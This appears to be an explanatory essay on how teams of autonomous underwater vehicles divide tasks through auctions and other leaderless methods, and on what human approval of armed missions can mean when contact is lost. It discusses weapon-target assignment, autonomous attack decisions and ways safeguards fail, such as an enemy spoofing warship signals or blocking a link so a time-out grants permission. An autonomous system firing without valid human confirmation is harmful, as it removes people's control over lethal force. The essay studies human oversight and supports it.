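*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes an auction without an auctioneer. Each vehicle keeps a table of the highest bid it has made or received for each task and which vehicle made it. Vehicles send their tables to any vehicle in range. A vehicle that receives a higher bid than its own enters it in the table and gives up the task. A fixed rule breaks ties. Because the tables include bids received from other vehicles, D's bid of 8 can reach C through A. After enough exchanges, all the tables agree.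 This version, the consensus-based auction algorithm, gives each vehicle one task at a time.

The consensus-based bundle algorithm, from the same work, lets a vehicle plan several tasks ahead. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still describes it as a cornerstone of the field. It repeats two steps:

1. Each vehicle builds a list. It adds the task that raises its own total score most, then the next best, until the list is full or nothing worth adding remains. Its bid for each task is the amount by which that task raised the total.
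2. The vehicles exchange bids. A vehicle that finds a higher bid for one of its tasks drops that task and every task it added afterwards.

The vehicles don't communicate during the first step, so their lists often overlap, as *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) explains for groups of satellites. The exchanges then remove the overlaps.

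When a vehicle is outbid on a task, it also drops the later tasks on its list, because its bids for them depended on the earlier ones. Suppose that at hour 4, C can choose between two search legs, Y, starting 2 km to its west, and X, starting 3 km to its east. Each is worth 5 and loses 5% of its remaining value for every kilometre C travels before starting it (ignoring the length of the legs themselves). C lists Y first and bids 4.5. It bids only 3.5 for X, because it would have to travel 2 km west and then 5 km back east to reach it. Then B outbids C on Y. C drops both legs, finds that it can now go straight to X, and bids 4.3. If C had kept its old bid, A could have taken X with a bid of 4.0 from more than 4 km away.

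### What the algorithm guarantees

Choi and colleagues proved that, after a limited number of exchanges, the vehicles agree on a division of tasks in which no two of them hold the same task. They also proved that this division is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. It is usually worth much more than that. Both proofs depend on conditions, and most of these can fail at sea.

The first condition is that a task's score must never rise because of other tasks already on the list. The 5% rule meets this condition, since a longer list only delays things. The simpler rule from hour 9, which takes off 1 point per kilometre, breaks it as soon as vehicles plan more than one task. Suppose two contacts lie in the same direction, at 3 km and 4 km, each worth 10 before the deduction. By itself, the farther one scores 6. If the vehicle is already going to the nearer one, the farther one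 adds only 1 km and scores 9. Vehicles may then go on outbidding each other without ever settling. In 2012, Luke Johnson and colleagues, including Choi and How, published a fix under which no bid may exceed the bids already on the list. The vehicle would then bid 7 for each contact. The auction settles, but the bids no longer show what the tasks are worth.

Even scores that meet the condition may not give the planners what they want. According to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), the usual scores are not designed to keep the team's total travel low.

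The vehicles must also stay in touch, directly or through one another, until they finish. The maximum number of rounds of exchange is the number of tasks times the number of hops a message needs to cross the team. With ten tasks and four vehicles in a line, each hearing only its neighbours, a message needs three hops, so the limit is 30 rounds. If a table entry takes 8 bytes, three entries fit into one of the Utah fleet's 30-byte packets and all ten need four packets. With one packet every 4 seconds and the vehicles taking turns, a round lasts 64 seconds and the worst case is 32 minutes. A submarine at 5 knots covers almost 5 km in that time. The single task at hour 9 needs at most three rounds of 16 seconds, or 48 seconds in total.

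Teams can reduce this traffic by having vehicles broadcast only when something has changed. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* reviews one variant that does this, which cut communication by 52% without making the allocation worse.

The vehicles don't need to agree about the world, which is an advantage under water. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that most auctions can still divide the tasks without conflicts when the vehicles have different information about the situation. The vehicles compare bids, so they don't have to agree on a map first. But the guarantee of half the best value assumes accurate scores. If D has drifted and is really 3.5 km from the contact, it still bids 8 when it should bid 6.5, and it beats C.

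Finally, the proofs cover a fixed set of tasks, but tasks such as B's contact can appear or change partway through a mission. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus* identifies this as a main difficulty in applying the algorithm.

### When C and D can't hear each other

If the link between C and D fails just after B makes its offer, little changes as long as A can hear both and pass D's bid on to C. But A may be out of range, and B may have gone silent because a submarine could be listening. C and D then each know of no bid higher than their own (7 for C, 8 for D), so both go.

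Rival leaders can cause the same double move, but only after a team has lost contact with one leader and chosen another. Among peers, one missing message is enough to cause it, because a vehicle that receives no bid can't tell whether one was sent.

This duplication may correct itself, since both vehicles are heading for the same place. At 1.5 metres per second, D arrives after about 22 minutes, when C still has 1 km to go, and by then they can probably receive each other's messages. C, which is unarmed, then receives the bid of 8 and gives up the task, leaving the armed D on the contact.

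Engineers are already adapting these auctions to weapons, and a duplicated attack would be much worse than a duplicated search leg. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) builds on the single-task auction to assign weapons to targets, with at most one weapon per target. If a team splits, a limit like that might hold only within each group, so two groups could each assign a weapon to the same target.

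Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six leaderless methods in simulation to see how much lost messages harm performance. In their main experiment, they put four robots on a grid with ten targets to visit and ran 500 versions of the problem under each of 25 communication conditions. A robot crossed a target off its list when it reached the target or received a report that another robot had. When reports went missing, several robots could visit the same target.

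Separate tests measured how well the robots could divide ten targets among themselves before moving. Only two methods gave a workable and stable division under every condition. In one, each robot plans for itself and some of its teammates, then corrects the plan using their messages. In the other, each robot solves the whole team's assignment from whatever information it has. Three of the other methods, including a version of the bundle algorithm for messages that arrive at irregular times, became unreliable as communication got worse.

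This suggests that when messages are scarce, a robot does better to predict what its teammates will do than to wait for their bids. The ranking is less certain to hold under water, because the simulated messages took about 0.04 seconds to arrive, while sound needs 2 seconds to cross 3 km.

### Predicting a silent teammate

Researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh built an underwater system on this idea in the 2000s. Sotzing (2009), in *The Design and Implementation of A Multi-Agent Architecture to Increase Coordination Efficiency*, gave every vehicle an identical copy of the mission plan and the same rule for choosing what to do next:

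1. Ignore goals that another vehicle is already working on.
2. Ignore goals that need equipment this vehicle lacks.
3. Of those left, keep only the goals with the highest priority.
4. Take the nearest.

The vehicles choose goals without bidding. Each one regularly broadcasts its position, its current goal, the goals it has completed and any new targets, and it expects no reply. If a teammate has been silent for too long, a vehicle estimates the teammate's current position and applies the rule on the teammate's behalf. It marks the result as a prediction and replaces it when a real message arrives. If two vehicles turn out to be working on the same goal, the nearer one continues and the other chooses again.

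A similar rule could prevent the double move at hour 9. If C has a rough estimate of D's position, it can calculate that D would bid 8, and it stays in the square even if it receives no message. But if C's last report from D is an hour old, D may be more than 5 km from the estimated position. C might then go as well, or each might wrongly calculate that the other is nearer, and neither would go.

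Sotzing tested this in simulated mine hunts and pipeline inspections with up to four vehicles, varying the share of messages that got through from 100% down to 10%. The score combined speed, missed goals, repeated goals and targets found, and was scaled so that the system's own performance under perfect communication equalled 100. In the two-vehicle mine hunt, the score stayed above 90 at every level of message loss. With prediction and re-selection switched off, it fell steadily as more messages were lost.

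Sotzing also tested the system with a deliberately faulty predictor that assumed everything was happening twice as fast as it was. The system still did nearly as well in most conditions, because the vehicles corrected their mistakes once contact returned. But in the pipeline inspections, the faulty version missed a target in 6 of 300 runs. In five of these, every vehicle had predicted that another was handling the target, and they all treated the mission as finished before any message could show otherwise.

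For comparison, Sotzing gave vehicles fixed scripts that made them wait for one another at set points. Some vehicles waited until their batteries ran out. But the scripts did best in the four-vehicle pipeline inspection, because having three vehicles follow the pipe and one inspect targets happened to be a very good way to divide the work. If planners can foresee the work that well, the vehicles gain little by dividing it themselves.

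### Opinions instead of bids

In October 2026, Thota, Paine and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms*, described a method without bids or winners. Each vehicle holds an "opinion" about every site it could visit, a number that rises as the site becomes more attractive. It keeps adjusting these numbers by a rule that looks roughly like this:

τ × (rate of change of z) = −d × z + u × S(α × z + γ × Z − κ × distance)

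z stands for the vehicle's own opinions and Z for the sum of its teammates' opinions. The first term makes opinions fade unless something renews them. Inside the brackets, α strengthens the vehicle's existing preferences, γ sets how much its teammates' opinions count, and κ makes distant sites less attractive. The function S raises the vehicle's opinion of the leading site and lowers its opinion of the rest, so it ends up with one choice. If u is too small, the vehicle stays undecided. The constant τ sets how quickly opinions change, which is fast compared with the vehicle's movement.

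The vehicle moves while it makes up its mind, and each metre toward a site makes that site more attractive still.

The sign of γ has the largest effect. If it is strongly negative, a teammate's interest in a site makes a vehicle less likely to choose it, and the team spreads out. If it is strongly positive, the vehicles copy one another and all gather at one site. At hour 9, a positive γ could bring all four vehicles, including D, to the contact. In simulations of this gathering, the vehicles most often chose the site nearest the middle of their starting positions, which is sensible for a meeting point but unrelated to which site matters most.

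People can also limit the number of vehicles at each site. Each site has a "price" that rises while too many vehicles favour it, which has the same effect as moving the site farther away. In one simulation, a site closed and a distant one needed a second vehicle. Depending on how quickly the prices changed, either one vehicle moved from site to site until it reached the distant one, or several vehicles moved, each displacing the next.

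Thota and colleagues then tried the method on ten simulated underwater vehicles and ten sites in a 6 km square. Messages reached 3.5 km, and each vehicle broadcast every 30 seconds without confirmation of receipt. In all three trials, the vehicles ended up at ten different sites. The total distance from their starting points to those sites was 4.5% to 16% longer than in the best possible assignment. This is a good result for such sparse communication, but three trials are very few, and all used the same sites.

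Poor connections caused duplication here too. In a simpler simulation, each vehicle could hear only those that started nearby. At one of the ranges tested, the vehicles never spread over all ten sites, however negative γ was. Some sites got two or more vehicles and others got none. With more links, even without every possible link, the team covered all ten sites.

An auction leaves a record that a person can read, such as "D bid 8, C bid 7." This method would instead leave a set of numbers that gradually moved apart. Someone reviewing the mission could replay them, but would probably find it harder to say why D went.

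### How much of this has been in the water

The bundle algorithm's guarantees are mathematical proofs, and the results from Lott and Honary and from Thota and colleagues come from simulations. Sotzing's system was tested in Threipmuir Reservoir, near Edinburgh, on 18 September 2008. The underwater vehicle Nessie III shared a small mine hunt with a simulated partner running on a computer on shore. In one run, they divided the search legs without missing or repeating any. In another, software errors led to some repeated work.

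Two weeks later, two real vehicles worked together in Loch Earn. REMUS, a fast survey vehicle, searched four legs of 200 m while the slower Nessie III inspected two simulated mines. The plan reserved the whole search for one vehicle, so the vehicles only had to divide the inspections. In the first trial, the mines were too far apart for Nessie III to reach both in time, so REMUS inspected one. After the researchers moved the second mine, Nessie III inspected both. The vehicles coordinated with 32-byte messages, about the size of a Utah packet.

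Ocean tests of this kind are rare. Tarnini, Iacoponi and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Control Behaviors of Multiple Low-cost AUVs Using Acoustic Communication*, observe that most research on controlling underwater swarms is done in simulation. They tested several vehicles in the ocean, but the vehicles were not dividing tasks. In one of the behaviours tested, each vehicle had to stay inside a boundary around an acoustic beacon. In the simplest version, a vehicle that has gone too far turns a little each time it measures its distance from the beacon. If the distance is growing faster than before, it turns the other way. The vehicle needs the beacon for this but no teammates, so a limit on area is one part of a person's approval that it can stay within even when the team is split.

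### Who set the numbers

Lott and Honary describe leaderless methods as spreading the decisions across the robots. But the four vehicles only work out bids and compare them. People decided beforehand which tasks a vehicle may offer, what each is worth and how to calculate a bid. Those choices largely determine who goes, as a few changes to the hour 9 auction show:

| Rule written before launch | Scores for A, C and D | Who goes if C and D can communicate | Who goes if they can't |
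|---|---|---|---|
| Contact worth 10, less 1 per km | 4, 7, 8 | D | C and D |
| Contact worth 6, less 1 per km | 0, 3, 4 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Contact worth 10, but D loses 2 points | 4, 7, 6 | C | C and D |
| Contact worth 10, but D may not bid | 4, 7, none | C | C |

In the second row, the team ignores the contact because a search leg has a higher value for every vehicle. A planner made that decision by choosing 6 instead of 10, perhaps weeks earlier and with no particular contact in mind.

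The rules in the third and fourth rows are both meant to keep D away, and they give the same result while the link works. When the link fails, the two-point deduction stops working, because D doesn't receive C's higher bid and its own 6 still beats the 5 for a search leg. A ban on D bidding doesn't depend on any message. But if C has sunk, the ban leaves the contact unclassified, because searching still scores higher for A. When the banned vehicle is armed, that is usually the better of the two errors.

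Planners have to write such a ban themselves. According to *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines*, the conventional bundle algorithm treats all vehicles as identical, so a weapon on one of them doesn't affect the allocation unless someone adds it to the rules. Sotzing's rule considers equipment, but it only excludes vehicles that have too little for a goal, not those that carry something extra. The method of Thota and colleagues could handle the ban easily. Each vehicle has a list of the sites it can choose and gives no weight to any other, so planners would only have to leave contacts off D's list.

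These methods also don't distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. *A Cooperative Dynamic Task Assignment Framework for COTSBot AUVs* (Abbasi, MahmoudZadeh and Yazdani, 2021) simulates a team of vehicles that kill crown-of-thorns starfish by injection, because the starfish destroy coral on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Each cluster of starfish has a priority rank and takes 60 to 90 seconds to treat, and the team tries to kill as many as it can before its batteries run out. If one vehicle drops out, the nearest may take over its share. The vehicles divide the killing as they would divide the legs of a search, and they don't ask anyone for approval because people have already decided that any starfish of this species is a target.

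Planners can also tie one task to another. Sotzing's plans can include a "completion lock", which requires a vehicle that starts one goal in a group to finish the rest before doing anything else. In the thesis's example, the same vehicle should go to a mine and destroy it, which is sensible. But if a planner used the same lock to join "close and classify" to an attack on a submarine, D would take on the attack because it was 1 km nearer than C.

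## What can a person approve before contact is lost?

A planner who locks "close and classify" to an attack has approved that attack before launch, perhaps without meaning to. The person who signs off a mission therefore needs to know what they are approving. It might be a broad aim, with the team working out everything else, or only one torpedo fired at one submarine.

### From a goal to a single shot

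A person can sign off at five points, shown here for the four-vehicle team from the widest to the narrowest.

| What the person approves | What they must know | Messages needed later | What should void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal: find out whether submarines use these waters | Every way the team might pursue it | None, though reports are the only check | The reason for the goal ends, or the team adopts a different goal |
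| A plan with mission limits: search, classify and track inside the square until hour 12 | What each vehicle can do, what else is in the area, and how the tasks might combine | None inside the limits, and a request for anything outside them | Leaving the square, running late, adding a task, or losing a vehicle the plan depends on |
| A class of target: any submarine that matches a list of sounds | How often the vehicles misidentify contacts, and what else in the area could match | News of friendly submarines or a ceasefire | Moving to other waters, a damaged sonar, or a new way of identifying contacts |
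| A named target: one submarine that people have already identified | Which submarine it is, and what is likely to be near it | News that it is no longer a target | Losing track of it, or confusing it with another vessel |
| One act: D fires one torpedo at this contact within ten minutes | The situation at that moment | A report from the team and an answer, just before firing | The ten minutes running out, the contact moving away, or another vehicle taking D's place |

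Plan approval can cover any of the first four, and only the last is act approval. The approvals can be nested. For example, a plan might let the team track any submarine but attack only a submarine the person has named.

If a person approves only a goal, almost nothing the team does can void the approval, because the team chooses the tasks. At hour 9, B could leave the square and D could close on the contact, and both would still be pursuing the goal. Approving only a goal suits a team that cannot communicate with the person, but it is a poor way to keep control of a weapon.

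Approving a class of target is riskier than it looks, because the share of identifications that are wrong depends on where the team is. Suppose the vehicles recognise 95% of enemy submarines and mistake 2% of other contacts for one. In waters where 20 of every 100 contacts are enemy submarines, about one in 13 of the contacts they label "enemy submarine" is something else. With the same vehicles and software in waters where only 1 in 100 contacts is an enemy submarine, about two in three of those labels are wrong. The person's approval should therefore lapse when the team moves to new waters, even if the list of sounds still applies.

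When the approval names a target, the difficulty is keeping track of it. If B loses the submarine for 20 minutes, a speed of 5 knots could take it 3 km from its last known position, and B could mistake any similar submarine within that distance for it. The same mistake could happen when B passes the track to C. A careful approver would require an unbroken track and define what counts as a break.

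Larger teams push people toward the wider approvals. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect human control to shift from individual units to the whole swarm as the number of units grows. With a good link, one person could approve each act of four vehicles, but probably not of a hundred. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also describe how, before a swarm is deployed, people set objectives, gather intelligence, study possible targets, and choose the weapons and the conditions for using them. The person who signs the plan depends on this work but may have done little of it.

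### When an approval should lapse

An approval should lapse when something the person relied on stops being true. The vehicles can check some of these things, such as their position, the time, damage and the number of weapons left. They can't detect a ceasefire or a change in a friendly submarine's route, so the person can set an expiry time on an approval that depends on such facts. If people on shore can be sure of friendly submarines' positions for only four hours, D's permission to attack should end at hour 4, even though the search goes on until hour 12.

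One permission can lapse while others remain in force. If D's sonar fails at hour 3, D should lose permission to attack, but it still needs permission to avoid collisions and travel to the recovery point. If B follows a contact out of the square, B is acting outside the approval, but A and C can keep searching under the approval.

Swapping two search legs between A and C shouldn't void the approval. But suppose the person signed because they expected D to stay near the edge of the square, away from contacts. Sending D to classify a contact would contradict that expectation, even though the task itself is approved. The vehicles can't act on an expectation that nobody wrote down, but D can check a written limit such as "D may not go within 5 km of a contact". Much of the work of approving a plan is finding such expectations, and experiments are needed to test how well people do it.

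### Orders that a computer can check

Software can find some of the gaps. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have worked on underwater vehicles since the early 1990s. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes their method for writing orders that both an officer and a vehicle can read. Raytheon, a weapons manufacturer, funded the work.

The method grew out of a problem with the school's first vehicle, Phoenix, which carried a program meant to reason like a submarine's commander. The program worked at sea, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. Phoenix's successor, Aries, used much simpler logic with a limited number of possible steps, so the researchers could check every possible outcome of a mission and show that the orders worked as intended.

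Ethical Control keeps that simplicity. The planner divides the mission into phases, each of which can end in success, failure or exception, and names the phase that follows each ending. For example, a vehicle that launches successfully starts the next phase, while one that fails to launch goes to a phase for troubleshooting or recovery. After an exception, the vehicle might hold its position and wait for instructions. The researchers added exceptions when they began writing ethical limits into orders, to cover cases where a vehicle has broken a limit or is about to.

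For the four vehicles, a "classify" phase could work like this:

- Success: the contact is a submarine inside the square, so the vehicle starts tracking it.
- Failure: the vehicle can't tell what the contact is, so it returns to its search leg.
- Exception: the contact is outside the square, so the vehicle stops at the boundary and saves a report for shore.

B's problem at hour 9 then has an answer that a person chose before launch.

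The planner writes the orders in a structured command language. Conversion programs turn them into logical statements that link the mission to its goals, its limits and the vehicle's equipment. Standard software then checks for missing entries, numbers outside their permitted range, forgotten prerequisites and contradictions. It could, for example, catch a tracking task given to a vehicle without a suitable sonar, or a path through the orders that lets D reach an attack phase without a permission step. After that, the planner runs the mission in a simulator. An officer still has to read the orders and be able to say that they understand and approve them. If the officer can't, Brutzman and colleagues treat the orders as probably ill-defined.

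Because each phase has only three endings, a computer can test every route. A simulated rescue in the project had eight phases, which give at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of endings if no phase repeats. Phases that repeat need a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of attempts, a deadline or a minimum battery level. When Brutzman and colleagues wrote, they had not yet automated this testing for all their missions.

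A team is much harder to check. If each of four vehicles has its own eight-phase mission, the endings can combine in up to 6,561⁴ ways, or about 1.9 million billion, without counting the different sequences in which the vehicles might act. Checking each vehicle's orders separately is still easy, but it won't show that A's failure and C's success together bring D to the contact. Brutzman and colleagues suggest that planning tools could compare the orders of several vehicles for interference and overlapping weapon zones. The published version of their command language was designed mainly for single robots, and they were still testing a version for several.

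Nor can a check for contradictions tell whether an order is wise. "Attack any ship that transmits like a warship" contradicts nothing.

### Four missions and four levels

Brutzman and colleagues developed the method on four naval missions of increasing difficulty. Each mission matches a level at which people could qualify a vehicle for service, much as sailors earn qualifications.

| Mission | The vehicle's job | What makes it difficult | Level |
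|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find the sailor and stay close until rescue | Working around the ship's own rescue, though the crew can take over at once | 1, basic: saving life close to the commander |
| Lifeboat | Find and track a lifeboat beyond the horizon | Distance and interrupted communication | 2, intermediate: saving life far from the commander |
| Pirate attack | Reach a merchant ship, warn the pirates, and attack if the commander orders it | Lethal force over a long mission | 3, advanced: lethal force over long periods, with restraint |
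| Hospital ship | Patrol around a group of ships | An enemy who sets a trap | 4, operational standard: lethal force in the face of deception |

Starting with rescues is sensible because questions about distance and lost contact arise even without weapons. In the lifeboat mission, the commander has to decide beforehand what the vehicle should do if the link fails. The pirate mission has separate phases for approach, warning and attack, and a person must confirm who the pirates are and order lethal force before the vehicle uses it. The planner also has to decide whether a vehicle low on ammunition should fight to the finish or stay in reserve.

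The levels rise with distance, duration and deception. None specifically covers a team that changes its own plan. A vehicle could qualify at level 4 on its own and still be part of a team whose combined behaviour nobody has tested.

### The hospital ship

In the hardest mission, an armed uncrewed system patrols around a group of ships. An enemy makes signals typical of a warship come from a hospital ship. Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders.

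Under one set, the system detects the signals, treats them as a threat and attacks at once. It hits a friendly or neutral ship, which Brutzman and colleagues count as a war crime. They expect the navy would then probably take all its uncrewed systems out of service.

The other set adds two steps. The system first compares the signals with its other information to judge whether the ship is a friend, a foe, neutral or unknown. A person must then confirm that judgement and permit the use of force. Nobody does, so the system doesn't attack. It reports the threat and starts searching for whoever is behind the signals.

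The case illustrates well why speed can be a weakness, since the enemy's plan depends on an automatic reaction. It is weaker evidence that human confirmation works, because the safer orders add both better identification and a person, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Brutzman and colleagues built the case as a decision diagram and a simulation, and did not test how often real officers would spot the trick. An officer who received only the report "warship signals at this position" might well confirm the attack.

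### If nobody can answer

Suppose D meets a similar trap at hour 9 and can't reach anyone. Brutzman and colleagues allow people to give authorisation and confirmation "either in real-time or in advance", including by storing them in the vehicle's memory. This works well for some decisions. For example, a person can confirm before launch that a certain strait is closed to friendly submarines that day, and D can use that fact at hour 9.

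But nobody can confirm in advance that these signals come from a warship. Before launch, a person can only confirm that signals of this kind count as hostile, and the enemy exploited that rule. With that confirmation in D's memory, the safer orders would be almost the same as the orders that led to the hospital ship being hit. They would still include the extra identification step, but the person would have given the confirmation before the signals were detected.

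So the planner has to decide how D should treat a missing answer. If it counts as an exception, D holds fire and goes on to track the contact, withdraw or report later. If it counts as permission after a certain time, an enemy can remove the safeguard by blocking the link. Brutzman and colleagues mention "time-outs for delegation" as one way to write rules of engagement into orders, so the method can express either choice. The hospital-ship mission uses the safer one, since an unmet requirement there means no attack.

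Missing messages can also invalidate a person's genuine approval. Brutzman and colleagues warn that failing to receive even one message, such as a permission, can invalidate everything a system does afterwards. They propose digital signatures, so that a vehicle can check who sent an order, and a shared record of messages that reveals gaps. Under water, D could detect from a gap that it had missed a message, but not what the message said. D should then treat its permission to attack as doubtful until it can find out what it missed.

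### A directive modelled on medicine

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" to govern an autonomous system while people can't communicate with it or intervene. The directive is a form of advance approval intended to keep the commander responsible. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

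A person who watches a vehicle cross an empty sea for hours stops paying attention, even with a perfect link. Devitt proposes that commanders work through missions in simulation beforehand, speeding up slow ones, such as long-range undersea surveillance, and slowing down very fast ones until a person can follow the decisions. The four vehicles' 12-hour mission might then take half an hour, and the commander could run it twenty times with the contact in a different place each time.

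For the commander to be responsible for what follows, Devitt sets three conditions:

- Autonomy: the commander decides freely. Someone who has received only selected facts, or who simply accepts a computer's recommendation, hasn't really made the decision.
- Knowledge: the commander understands the likely outcomes, with help from experts. This includes knowing when the sensors are unreliable. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor is 95% confident that it sees an enemy truck, but an adversary has put out cardboard wheels to fool it.
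- Capability: the commander can reason about probabilities and complicated hypothetical situations, and knows how the system makes decisions and what makes it stop.

The directive would have nine parts. It would describe the system, the conditions it can work in, the types of mission it may carry out, and the legal and other rules that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. The remaining parts would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged vehicles, and the records people need for a later review. During the mission, the system would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and record any differences. It would transfer its records when contact returns.

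A directive should also state what the system won't do, and Devitt includes failures to act among the things a commander is responsible for. For example, the four vehicles could pass a stranded boat, and a plan that lists only search, classify and track doesn't specify whether they should help even if that reveals their position.

According to Devitt, if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, the directive should explain why and open the reasons to scrutiny. Devitt doesn't claim that a directive makes such a weapon acceptable, and leaves each country to decide what its directives must contain.

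### Patients and commanders

One objection to comparing a commander's approval with a patient's consent is that the patient consents to what will happen to them, while the commander decides what will happen to other people. Devitt accepts that the commander usually runs no physical risk, but replies that the commander does risk legal responsibility and the psychological harm of having caused a wrongful death.

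That answer explains why a commander might take the directive seriously, but not where the commander's authority comes from. A patient may refuse treatment because it is the patient's own body. The crew of a submarine haven't consented to anything, so the permission to attack them has to come from elsewhere, mainly the commander's office and the laws of war. Devitt's conditions are still a reasonable test of whether the commander made the decision properly, but they can't show that the commander was entitled to make it.

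A medical directive is also read by a doctor or relative, who applies the patient's wishes and can notice that the patient never imagined this situation. Devitt sees an advantage in a machine that can't change its mind or depart from the authorised actions. This makes the machine more predictable, but it also means no person is there to notice that the directive no longer fits. In a team, several machines apply their instructions at once, and Devitt acknowledges a need to test what happens when systems overlap.

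Devitt cites a large body of evidence that medical directives, even when people interpret them, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few conversations beforehand are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt hopes that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a small set of functions that people can plan for. That is reasonable for a search inside a square, but much less convincing for an encounter with an enemy who is trying to create a situation nobody planned for.

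The medical model probably transfers best to refusals, its original use. If circumstances change, a directive that forbids D to fire after hour 4 will probably result in a missed target, while one that permits D to fire may lead D to sink the wrong submarine.

### Does planning count as control?

In the usual terms, a person "in the loop" approves each attack, and a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Nobody can do either while D is out of contact, so whether any advance permission to attack is acceptable depends partly on whether planning counts as control.

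*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law, argues that people could still be in a "wider loop". It divides targeting into six steps: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing capabilities, deciding and assigning forces, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. People choose the features that a target must have and decide whether to deploy the weapon in a particular place. On this view, a person still decides to use force, but does so earlier.

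The advisers treated activation as the last moment at which anyone can weigh the legal questions, and wanted more restraint the longer the gap between activation and attack. By that standard, an armed vehicle that searches for 12 hours needs much more caution than a torpedo that runs for ten minutes. AIV and CAVV also thought that people would leave the wider loop only if a weapon could adapt to changing surroundings and attack targets that nobody had programmed or anticipated. They considered such weapons unlikely for decades. A team that gives itself new tasks is somewhat closer to such a weapon, even if each vehicle is simple.

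The Dutch government placed people in the wider loop in its response of March 2016. GroenLinks, a green party in parliament, objected that the government should insist on control that was at least "on the loop". The government replied that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control when people use them responsibly, but fully autonomous weapons are not. It rejected fully autonomous weapons. In July 2021 the government still held that people must always be in the wider loop.

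Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that this is too permissive. They accept that planning can settle a great deal when people already know a target exists and where it is. It settles much less when the weapon looks for targets of opportunity, because nobody has chosen a particular target. If the weapon searches for a long time, the conditions that justified its launch may have changed before it finds one.

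They also reject the opposite solution, a single strict rule for every weapon. Systems such as the American Phalanx shoot down incoming missiles, often too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A ban on everything that fires without individual approval would include them. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
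2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules based on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Level 4 might be enough for a purely defensive system, and level 3 might be enough for a target that people chose during planning, or on the high seas where no civilians are present. But long searches, learned decision-making and swarming all make a weapon less predictable, so each is a reason to return to levels 1 and 2.

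Hunting a submarine on the high seas suggests level 3 for D, but D's long search and membership of a team suggest level 1 or 2. All three levels normally require a person to act at about the time of the attack, so under this scheme D would hardly ever be allowed to fire while out of contact. Even if the target had been chosen beforehand, someone would have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed.

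The exception is a mission so tightly limited in space and time that people can trace every targeting decision to a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of missiles fired together at a specific line of tanks. A person has chosen the tanks, and the missiles divide them among themselves. The British Brimstone missile, by contrast, can search for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. The operator has good reason to think there are targets in the box, but the missile picks them. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not allow it as an exception.

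In the four-vehicle example, they draw the line between approving a named target and approving a class of target within an area. This distinction is sound, and the arithmetic about misidentified submarines supports it. Their evidence from Brimstone is less relevant in deep water, where there are far fewer civilians than in Afghanistan. Britain found the missile's original, fully autonomous mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in that war, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target by laser. Even where there are no civilians, though, a person on shore might know about a ceasefire or a friendly submarine nearby, which D couldn't discover.

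The Dutch position later moved toward rules that depend on context. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) urged the government to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of partly autonomous ones. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, agreed. They considered limits on target type, duration, area and circumstances a good basis for regulation, and these are close to a list of mission limits. They declined to fix one definition of meaningful human control because, they wrote, stopping a missile on the open sea calls for a different degree of control from fighting in a crowded area. Their view matches Amoroso and Tamburrini's that one rule won't fit every weapon. But they didn't answer, as Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to, how much control a person must have when no agreed exception applies.

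### The price of asking first

Act approval avoids most of these difficulties, because a person decides about a particular attack with recent information, but it is hard to get under water. The simplest way to ask is to send a vehicle to the surface, where radio works. Suppose D is 100 m down and climbs and dives at 0.5 metres per second, and the person needs ten minutes to read the report and decide. D is back at its depth after about 17 minutes. In that time a submarine at 5 knots covers 2.6 km, and D is too slow to catch up.

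A team could divide the work, with C surfacing to ask the question while B keeps listening and D stays near the contact. B would then have to send its report to C by acoustic link, and C would have to send the answer to D. At the Utah fleet's data rate, a 600-byte report takes 80 seconds to send if no data is lost. C also has to surface close enough to the others to stay in acoustic range, so anyone who sees it learns roughly where the team is.

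With a relay at the surface, such as the kayaks Schneider and Schmidt used, C doesn't have to climb. But the relay is visible the whole time and adds another point of failure. Brutzman and colleagues describe mobile relays as rare in naval networks at sea, so planners can't count on having one.

The team could also wait for its next scheduled call. If a contact may appear at any time, the average wait is half the time between calls:

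| Time between calls | Calls in 12 hours | Average wait | Distance a submarine covers in that time at 5 knots | Area it could then be in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 6 hours | 56 km | 9,700 km² |
| 3 hours | 4 | 90 minutes | 14 km | 610 km² |
| 1 hour | 12 | 30 minutes | 4.6 km | 67 km² |
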